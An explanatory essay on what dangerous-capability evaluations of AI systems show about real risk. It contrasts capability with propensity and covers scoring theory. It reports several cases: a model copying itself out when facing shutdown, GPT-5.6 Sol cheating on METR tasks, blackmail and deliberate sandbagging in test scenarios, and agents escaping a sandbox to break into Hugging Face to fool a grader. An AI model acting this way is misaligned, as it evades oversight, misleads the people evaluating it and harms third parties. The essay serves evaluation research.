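# From dangerous AI capabilities to actual risk: what capability evidence does and does not show

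## From a dangerous capability to a risk: the steps in the argument

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, usually before a release, and several developers publish the results in reports that accompany their models. The results inform decisions about whether to release a system, to whom, and with what protections. It is less clear how much a positive result shows about the likelihood and severity of actual harm.

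Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam, a language model that anyone can download, a score of 52% on the 107 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test that involve no images. Human experts scored 21.1%. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is right only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Other models have a similar lead over experts. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at 40.7% on a 101-question version where experts scored 22.0%.

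The gap in scores is weaker evidence about the chance that somebody causes an outbreak than it might seem. Reflection AI cautions that the test does not directly assess whether a model would give harmful help, whether an experiment would succeed, or how much better a person would do in the laboratory with the model than without it. The questions also leave out explicitly hazardous material. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does not regard the biology tests that developers describe in public as strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, though it thinks they make the danger plausible.

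### The vocabulary

A guard dog illustrates most of the terms. The dog's *capability* is what it can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to perform. A trainer with a padded sleeve can test whether its bite would break an arm. AI testers similarly try different prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance they can, which researchers call elicitation. Many dogs with a dangerous bite never use it. The dog's *propensity* is how often it bites of its own accord in a given kind of situation, such as when a stranger leans over the gate.

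A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is, so the dog is a hazard even while it sleeps behind a locked gate. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The same dog poses almost no risk on a farm without visitors and a considerable risk beside a school. Safety engineers identify hazards first and then assess their risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers justify the claim that an AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and treats assessing its risk as a further task. By these definitions, a virology score is at most evidence of a hazard.

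*Safeguards* are measures that stop people, or the system itself, from using a capability to cause harm. The dog has a muzzle and a fence. An AI system may have training to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and isolation from outside networks. *Access* covers who can use the system, in what version, and with what tools and permissions. For the dog, it covers who has the key to the yard and who may let the dog off its lead. Different users can have different levels of access. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes tests of this kind, sets apart 149 questions about legitimate but exploitable research that a model should refuse to the general public and answer for verified researchers. *Deployment context* is the setting of use, such as the farm or the school in the dog's case. For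 an AI system, it includes who the users are, what materials they have, and how well possible targets can defend themselves.

### Five premises

To get from Beam's 52% to a conclusion about risk, each of these has to hold to some degree:

1. The test score shows a real capability.
2. Someone, or the system itself, tends to use that capability harmfully.
3. The capability is within reach despite safeguards and limits on access.
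4. It adds to what people could do anyway, and it works in real conditions.
5. The harm that results is severe.

The score is direct evidence that the model has the capability and of very little else, and even that inference can go wrong. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. A model receives some code with a flaw in it and has to exploit the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. If the exercise was in the training data, the model may simply reproduce the solution from memory, and the testers learn little about whether it could find a new flaw. Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer help to show what new abilities AI has gained. Recent gains came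 mostly on a smaller group of hard tasks, which are also the ones that theory connects with real-world risk. A high total score may therefore come largely from questions that every recent model gets right.

Even if the capability is real, showing that a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to civilisational catastrophe. In virology, the attempt would most likely begin with a person. Someone would have to want to cause an outbreak and turn to a language model for help, and examining the model cannot show how many such people there are. They would then have to get that help despite any refusals, filters and account checks.

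Developers of downloadable models base much of their argument on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Meta's Code World Model scored 23.8% on the virology test, about level with the experts, while three open models already available scored between 25.7% and 40.7%. Meta concluded from this and similar results that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the danger, and released it. The reasoning is sound within limits, but the result depends on which models are used for comparison, and those models keep getting stronger. When Reflection AI compared Beam with other models on a newer version of the test, Beam scored 52% and the best of the others scored 56.4%, so Beam did not stand out. Each release in a long series could add almost no risk compared with the one before, even as the total risk grew substantially.

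A capability that tests have measured correctly can still fail to cause harm in real conditions. Gekker and colleagues point out that malicious code will probably do no damage in a monitored network if most basic security products detect it, even if it is impressive that a model wrote it. In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and manual skill. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

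Severity also depends on facts outside the model. Shevlane and colleagues define an "extreme" risk as one with damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. The same troubleshooting knowledge could lead to an infection in one laboratory or to a pandemic, depending on the pathogen and how quickly other people respond. A model's score on a virology test doesn't measure either of these factors.

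Test designers can also work through these steps in reverse. They start with a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm with the system and by what steps, and work back to the ability the system would have to add. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, an official worries that software developers who work at a power plant or similar facility might attack it from inside. The test can leave out general programming skill, which these people already have, and scouting the target from outside, which they don't need to do. It should measure the ability to move from machine to machine inside the network without setting off standard security products. Such a test is much more useful to the official than a general hacking score.

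### Equal scores, unequal risk

Beam's 52% tied it with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another model that anyone can download. On a separate test of 398 high-risk biology requests that a model ought to refuse, Beam refused 64.6%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was in a group that refused 35.9% or fewer, according to Reflection AI. Beam is therefore less useful to a person who simply types in a dangerous question, although the two models scored the same on virology knowledge.

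The size of that advantage is uncertain. The refusal test used a single message for each request, so it does not show how either model would respond to someone who keeps rephrasing. Someone able to retrain a downloaded model can also try to remove its refusals altogether. Meta left such retraining out of its own assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. If that assumption is right, the refusal rates reflect a real difference in risk between Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the difference may be very small when the user is a skilled team.

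Two Anthropic systems are a clearer example because they have the same underlying capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available for general use, with extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports, citing the company, that Mythos 5.1 is available only to participants in trusted access programmes. It is not obvious which carries more risk, since Fable 5.1 has tighter limits and Mythos 5.1 has fewer users, all of them vetted.

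The earlier Fable 5 passed certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As long as this rerouting worked, a test of the underlying model would overstate the help an ordinary user could get on those subjects.

### Misuse and unprompted harm

A person can use an AI system to cause harm, or the system can cause harm without anyone directing it to. In misuse, the user supplies the intent and the system complies. The system need not have every skill the plan requires, because the user can provide some of them or, as Shevlane and colleagues note, hire other people or use other AI systems for the rest. A modest capability may be enough if it is the one the user lacks. The protections that matter most are the ones between the user and the capability, such as refusals, filters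 and checks on who may have an account.

Unprompted harm, which researchers usually call misalignment, involves no malicious user, so the risk depends on the system's own propensity to cause harm. Reflection AI gives an example from a simulated workplace, where the model Beam was told it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could complete the work, though nobody in the scenario wanted this. It did not disclose the copying, although its reasoning typically acknowledged that the export was against the rules. Its stated reasoning was about finishing the task, not survival. That distinction matters for diagnosis but would hardly reassure an operator who had lost track of where the model was running.

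The company is cautious about what such a simulation can show. For the behaviour to occur in practice, the model would have to be able to get past real controls, a real deployment would have to offer the same opportunity, and the behaviour would have to persist outside scenarios that the model may recognise as artificial. Restricting public access would do little to reduce this risk. A system that a developer uses only internally, perhaps to write code, already has access to that developer's machines, and Shevlane and colleagues suggest that such use could also call for evaluation. The risk depends on the system's permissions and whether anyone is monitoring it.

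A test result can therefore matter for one route and hardly at all for the other. Virology knowledge in a chatbot with no tools is a concern mainly because of what a user might do with it. Skill at breaking into computers matters for both routes, because a criminal could direct a model to use it and an autonomous system with network access could use it without being asked.

### Where the practice came from

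Early tests of this kind came before any settled theory of how to do them. Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves on their own. OpenAI and its outside testers also tested GPT-4's abilities in cyber operations and in buying certain chemicals. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes described this work and proposed a framework with two parts: dangerous capability evaluations, which test how far a model can cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to do so, including whether it resists malicious users.

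They also offered a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The rule makes this assumption without evidence, as a precaution, and requires the developer to show strong controls against misuse and strong assurance about the model's behaviour. Developers later wrote capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures, into their safety policies. These thresholds can be quite concrete. Meta's framework, for example, includes the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill.

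The view that both kinds of test are needed has since become common. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on comments from more than 100 participants at a conference in Singapore, defines the aim of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm. It calls for assessing dangerous capabilities, and adds that judging how likely they are to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use them. It also describes the science of both as being at an early stage. One system gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again pairs the two assessments and repeats that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

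Published assessments often cover a model's capabilities more thoroughly than its propensities. Meta ran a long series of cybersecurity and biology tests on its Code World Model but reported only one propensity test, on honesty. It also looked for a tendency to seek power or resist correction, found nothing of concern, and left those results out because it considered the research too immature to interpret.

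## What a system can do and what it tends to do

A tester can measure a model's capability to break into servers by directly asking it to break into one. To measure its propensity to do so, the tester gives it an ordinary job on a network that has a poorly protected server and counts how often it breaks in unasked. The same model could break in 80% of the time in the capability test and never in the propensity test. Both tests measure how often the model breaks in, but under different conditions, so the results depend heavily on how testers choose those conditions and score what happens.

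### Success when the model attempts the task

Philosophers have long proposed that a person can do something when they would succeed if they tried. A pianist on a train can play a sonata, because she would play it if she sat down at a piano and tried. It is unclear whether language models try to do anything in the human sense, so the analysis needs a substitute for trying. One option is to count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation for it is that the model was aiming at that task. On this account, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it attempts the task. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings that control how the model picks its words. A refusal is not an attempt, so it is not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

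Requiring a model to attempt the task also excludes correct answers it gives for other reasons. If a user tells a model to reply "102" to everything and then asks for 17 times 6, the model gives the right answer without multiplying. A tester can detect this by varying the question. A model that is multiplying will answer 108 when 17 becomes 18, and will still answer 102 when the tester only rewords the question. A model that is following the instruction will answer 102 every time. The same check can detect memorised answers, such as a memorised solution to a hacking exercise, which usually stops working when the tester alters the flaw. The check is harder to apply to translation, where almost any change to a passage changes the correct answer. It is also hard to know how far to reword a question before a memorised answer stops being useful.

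Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what a person or system does on a particular occasion. Poor performance in poor conditions is weak evidence against competence. Solved examples in a prompt improve performance partly by clarifying which task to attempt, while an instruction to reason step by step makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Wording that suits one model may hold another back, so giving both the same prompt is not always a fair comparison.

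Under this analysis, it is easier to establish a capability than to rule one out. A model that reliably succeeds at a task under one set of conditions can do the task. A claim that it can't must also hold for every prompt and tool that nobody has tried.

### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a test score is an inference about capability, and that the inference depends on a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. Evaluators rarely state theirs. Most of them report an average, which amounts to using classical test theory, an approach from early twentieth-century work on human testing. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε:

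φ = θ + ε

A percentage score counts every question equally, and the errors cancel out over many questions. Item response theory, which many adaptive exams use, takes account of which questions a test-taker gets right, because some are harder or better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can therefore receive different ability estimates. Cognitive diagnostic models treat capability as a set of separate skills. A question that draws on several skills may require all of them, or any one may be enough.

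The choice of theory matters for hazardous tasks. Suppose a project requires five skills, and a model scores 90% on tests of four of them and 0% on the fifth. Its average is 72%, which sounds alarming, but the model would never complete the project alone. However, a user who already has the fifth skill might get more help from the model than you would expect from its average.

Jo and Wilson also doubt that a language model's errors are random. Performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings and the surrounding conversation, so they add terms for these to the equation for each question i:

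φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s is the effect of the question's wording and structure, r is the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses, and g is the effect of context such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Adding more questions does not remove an error that comes from the system prompt, because every question shares that prompt. It helps to know the test conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the type of access, the configuration, the tools and the limit on tokens or queries in its framework for describing evaluations.

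### Capability in a particular setting

A locksmith without her tools still has the skill to pick locks, but she can't pick one until she gets them back. AI systems have capabilities in both senses. If a filter blocked every harmful answer a model produced, the model could still produce them, but the product that combines the model and the filter could not give them to users. In their 2023 work on auditing AI systems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues drew a similar distinction between a system's capabilities in general and those it can reach in its setting.

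A system may be able to reach more than its operator intended. An agent with permission only to read files might find a password in one of them and use it to open a database. An assessment based on the official list of permissions would miss this.

A system can also have a capability in one setting that it lacks in general. For example, a model that has only memorised an exploit for one software flaw can still do damage on a network full of machines with that flaw. Testers are right to discount the memorised exploit as evidence of general hacking skill, but the owner of those machines should still treat it as a threat.

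### When too much and too little both cause failure

Testers usually report a propensity as a rate, such as the share of prompts that produce a biased answer. The rate depends heavily on the prompts they choose. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a way to measure the propensity itself, so that the result carries over to new tasks.

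They start with a standard curve from item response theory, which gives the probability P that a test-taker succeeds on an item:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The test-taker's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is b, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The probability of success is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, and it always increases with ability.

That is not true of a tendency such as caution. An investor can lose money by being reckless and also by refusing every risk. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two curves together:

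P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the model's position on a scale, for example from risk-seeking to risk-averse. The factor containing b_l drops towards zero when the model has too little of the tendency, and the factor containing b_u does so when it has too much, so their product rises and then falls as θ increases.

Without a correction, the hill-shaped curve always peaks below 1, and its peak is lower for narrow intervals than for wide ones. That would be wrong, because an item with a narrow interval can still be easy for a model with the right tendency. The correction makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals and rescales it. If r is half the width of the interval, the correction replaces a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and sets the scaling factor A to 1/σ(a′r)². The probability is then exactly 1 at the midpoint and roughly 0.5 at each limit.

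One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance is the best choice. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, the item's limits are −3 and 1. A very reckless model takes the $500 gamble, and a slightly overcautious one takes the $10. The half-width r is 2. If a = 1, then a′ = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and A ≈ 1.08. For a model at θ = 2, which is more cautious than the upper limit, the two factors are σ(1.65 × 5) ≈ 1.00 and σ(1.65 × −1) ≈ 0.16. Multiplying them by A gives a probability of about 0.17. Other positions on the scale give the following results.

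| Position θ | Probability of the best choice |
|---|---|
| −4 (extremely risk-seeking) | 0.17 |
| −3 (lower limit) | 0.54 |
| −1 (midpoint) | 1.00 |
| 0 (no bias) | 0.90 |
| 1 (upper limit) | 0.54 |
| 2 (clearly risk-averse) | 0.17 |

A model with no bias about risk should take the $15 option every time, but the formula gives it a value of only 0.90 because the peak is always at the middle of the interval.

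The standard curve is a special case of the hill-shaped curve. If an item has no upper limit, b_u goes to infinity and the factor containing it becomes 1, leaving σ(a(θ − b_l)), the ability curve with b_l as the difficulty. In this framework, a capability is a tendency that a system cannot have too much of. This holds only for success on a test item. For public safety, a system can be too good at hacking.

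### How much propensities add to prediction

To estimate a model's position, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign an interval to each item, using written descriptions of seven levels from −3 to +3. They recorded which items the model got right and calculated the value of θ that made those results most probable. They tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). The twelve models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and ten open models from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families. They ran each model without a system prompt and with system prompts that asked for a bias at each of the seven levels.

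Most models followed the prompts closely, and the correlation between the requested and the measured level was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. Exceptions included the Nemotron model, whose correlation on extraversion was only 0.12. Models also differed without a system prompt. Llama 3.2, a small model, scored −2.79 on risk, close to the risk-seeking end of the scale.

The researchers tried to predict which questions a model would get right. They used 360 questions with accompanying texts, half of which did not contain the answer, so a model with a habit of overreaching would tend to fail on those. They rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, then trained one predictor on the ratings and another on the ratings plus the propensity intervals. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model got right above one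 it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the ability ratings alone, the average was between 0.67 and 0.69, depending on the bias in the system prompt. Adding ultracrepidarianism raised it by a little under 0.02, and adding the other three propensities as well did not consistently raise it further.

They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including LSAT and SAT questions. When the predictor was tested on a benchmark absent from its training data, including propensities gave a gain of 0.019 and helped for 10 of the 12 models. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

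These are small improvements. According to the abstract, the combination predicts better than either measure separately, but the main comparisons have no predictor that uses propensities alone, so they support only the claim that the combination predicts better than capabilities do. The questions were also harmless and had short answers. A dangerous propensity would do the most damage in long tasks, in social settings and when systems act on their own. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in those settings, but they leave this for future work.

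### Refusals that further training removes

If a model refuses every request for help with a dangerous pathogen but gives expert answers after brief retraining, then under the conditional analysis the original model fairly clearly had the capability and a low propensity to use it. Training a model to refuse mostly reduces how often it attempts such answers and has little effect on how good the attempts are.

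Strictly speaking, retraining produces a different model, so the retrained model's answers are only indirect evidence about the original. The evidence is strong if the retraining took very little computing power compared with the original training. But if the retraining included many virology papers, the model may have learned the subject from them.

Refusals also complicate test scores. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its score is 45% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if the tester leaves them out. The 45% score is closer to what a casual user would get, but 75% is the better estimate of capability if the refused questions were no harder than the others.

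Refusals that no prompt or retraining could remove are a harder case. The model would still succeed if it attempted the task, but nothing could make it try, so it seems wrong to call that a capability. The analysis can handle this by also requiring that someone could get the model to try in practice. Capability then depends partly on access, since anyone with the right skills can retrain a downloadable model, whereas the user of a chatbot can usually change only the prompt.

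### A goal and an obstacle

The model Beam copied itself in a simulated workplace when it faced shutdown. A model like this might still behave well on almost every task, because few tasks combine a goal with an obstacle that it could remove by breaking a rule.

This kind of propensity is hard to see in an overall average. Suppose one task in 10,000 has such an obstacle, and the model breaks the rules in 30% of those tasks. Its overall misbehaviour rate is then 0.003%. At a million tasks a day, that is about 30 incidents daily. To predict them, an operator needs to know the 30% rate and how often such obstacles come up, which depends on the deployment, not the model.

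Testers also have to decide how narrowly to describe the situation. "Office work" covers so many cases that the average rate of misbehaviour is close to zero. A description that fits only one scripted scenario gives an operator no basis for predicting what will happen in any other.

Low rates of misbehavior can also come from a lack of skill. A model that tries to copy itself but gets the command wrong will look well behaved to a tester who counts only completed copies. A more skilled successor with the same tendency would look much worse. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues dealt with this by writing easy questions, so that a wrong answer was more likely to reflect a tendency than a lack of ability. Testers of autonomous agents can count attempts as well as successes.

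### Cheating on the test

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR, formerly ARC Evals, had particular difficulty testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

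METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

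| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer points out that, by the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Scoring every cheating attempt as a success would put GPT-5.6 Sol at nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test.

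If evaluators count attempts that involved cheating as failures, they assume the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, although it might have solved some of them. If they count these attempts as successes, they credit the model with programming skill when it showed skill at finding weaknesses in a test. This skill also matters for cybersecurity, but the tasks were not meant to measure it.

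The conditional analysis supports leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated, because they were not attempts at the task METR set. But this removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Excluding the attempts also gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve, and the results do not establish that.

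METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence the cheating rate. If so, clearer instructions might produce more attempts without cheating and a better estimate of capability.

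The cheating is more informative as evidence about propensity. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this kind of misbehaviour, including attempts at concealment, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would be more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. A low measured rate of misbehaviour is therefore reassuring only if the testers would have detected a high rate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

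### Capability multiplied by intent

Security analysts faced a similar problem with rival states. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat a state perceives is its estimate of a rival's capability multiplied by its estimate of the rival's intent. Multiplication makes sense because a friendly neighbour with a large army poses little threat, as does a hostile one with no weapons. For AI, the intent could be a user's, in cases of misuse, or the system's own propensity could take its place.

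The formula is less useful when intent changes quickly. A coup can turn a friendly government hostile overnight, but armies take years to build. Suppose a rival's capability is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its intent is 0.05, which gives a threat of 0.04. If there is a one-in-four chance that its intent will rise to 0.9 within a year, the expected intent is about 0.26 and the threat is 0.21, about five times as high. A government that needs a year to prepare should use the higher figure. Later theorists modelled the changes directly. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent" on the stability* (Saperstein, 1994) describes a long line of models of how military capability evolves, and newer attempts to model intent by tracking how friendly or hostile nations are to each other.

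An AI system's propensities can change even faster than a government's intentions. In the experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, GPT-4o's score on the scale of preference for red over blue ranged from −2.83 to 2.85 depending on the system prompt. Copies of one model can also run under many prompts at the same time, so there may be no single value for intent to put into the formula.

Multiplying average capability by average propensity can also give the wrong answer when the two are correlated. Suppose half the copies of a model have powerful tools, a capability of 0.9 and a harmful propensity of 0.2, while the other half have few tools, a capability of 0.1 and a harmful propensity of 0. The averages are 0.5 and 0.1, and their product is 0.05. Multiplying capability by propensity within each half and then averaging the results gives 0.09, nearly twice as much.

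The precautionary rule from Shevlane and colleagues assumes misuse or misalignment, which amounts to setting intent at its maximum. This is reasonable when a developer could not respond in time to a change, for example because it has published the model's weights and cannot take them back. If the developer can monitor the system and withdraw it within hours, the system's current propensity deserves more weight.

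## Tests and incidents that show how systems tend to behave

The second premise in the argument from a test score to a risk is that someone, or the system itself, tends to use the capability harmfully. Records of crime and terrorism give some idea of how often people try to do this, but evidence about systems has to come from watching what they do when nobody has told them to do harm.

A single harmful act is weak evidence of how a system tends to behave. It counts for more if nobody asked for the act, the system had another way to do its work, it had information that the act was off limits, and it does the same again when testers change the details. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR has drawn up for inquiries into AI misbehaviour. They include which safeguards were active, whether the system tried to deceive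 people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Researchers get this evidence from scenarios they build to provoke misbehaviour, and from incidents that nobody planned.

### Scenarios built to tempt a model

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In one version, the model had a goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. It could learn from the emails that the company's goals had changed, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. Although nobody had suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

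To create that situation, the researchers removed the ordinary options until the model had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm, and they made the compromising facts hard to miss. They acknowledged both points and reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use. When they added instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, so the model still disobeyed a direct instruction in more than a third of runs.

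The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider in its reasoning whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that recognising a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, restrains the model. However, the model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, so something else about the runs could have affected both that conclusion and its behaviour.

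Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI ran a more direct experiment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user does not share. The researchers counted covert actions, meaning cases where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one scenario, the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it does too well in chemistry, and can then get questions wrong on purpose. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%. After the researchers trained the models to reason about written rules against such behaviour, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

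Part of that improvement may come from models recognising the tests, because they mentioned being tested more often in their reasoning after the training. To check this, the researchers edited the reasoning to affirm or deny that the scenario was a test, and covert actions became rarer in the first case and more common in the second. The measured rate is therefore probably lower than the rate in similar real situations, by an unknown amount.

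### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Trainers reported striking conversations with their animals, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing followed prompts from people around the animal. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers studying scheming risk the same mistakes, because they attribute human traits too readily, rely heavily on anecdotes and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for.

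In the blackmail study, the objection is that the 96% rate may measure how well a model continues a story whose author has left a secret in plain view. A model with some drive to avoid replacement could write the same email as a model that has learned from many thrillers. To tell them apart, researchers need control conditions that change one element at a time. Anthropic ran some of these and found that either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, but the secret was still in the inbox.

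Defenders of these scenarios can reply that a stress test isn't meant to estimate how often a behavior occurs. An engineer who bends a beam until it cracks learns where it cracks, even though the test doesn't predict how many bridges will fall. Defenders can also reply that a model acting out a thriller with a real email account would send a real email. The experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI partly meets the demand for controls, because it changed the model's reasoning about being tested and compared the results.

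These replies justify still treating the scenarios as evidence that a behaviour is possible, but not treating the 96% figure as a forecast. They also leave open whether models would do anything similar outside a scripted scenario. Three sets of incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 bear on that question.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain hidden text. Under the instructions, using any other route counted as failure. To estimate the models' maximum ability, OpenAI (2026) reduced their refusals and left out the filters that block high-risk hacking in its products. The agents had no direct internet access and could install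 software packages only through an internal server.

The agents got out through that server by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They also found they could leave messages for one another on the server, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and reached its production systems and private data. The great majority were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

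OpenAI first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR, which investigated with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of those tasks. Within hours they had found a way to generate the hidden text without hacking the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that an automated grader would check their transcripts and reject any text they had obtained improperly.

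METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier runs. When it had to pick one primary motive, it picked the grader for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely and notes that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI wasn't using the grader that the agents were trying to fool, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the text they already had.

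The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the break-in was out of scope. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. METR's scan found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

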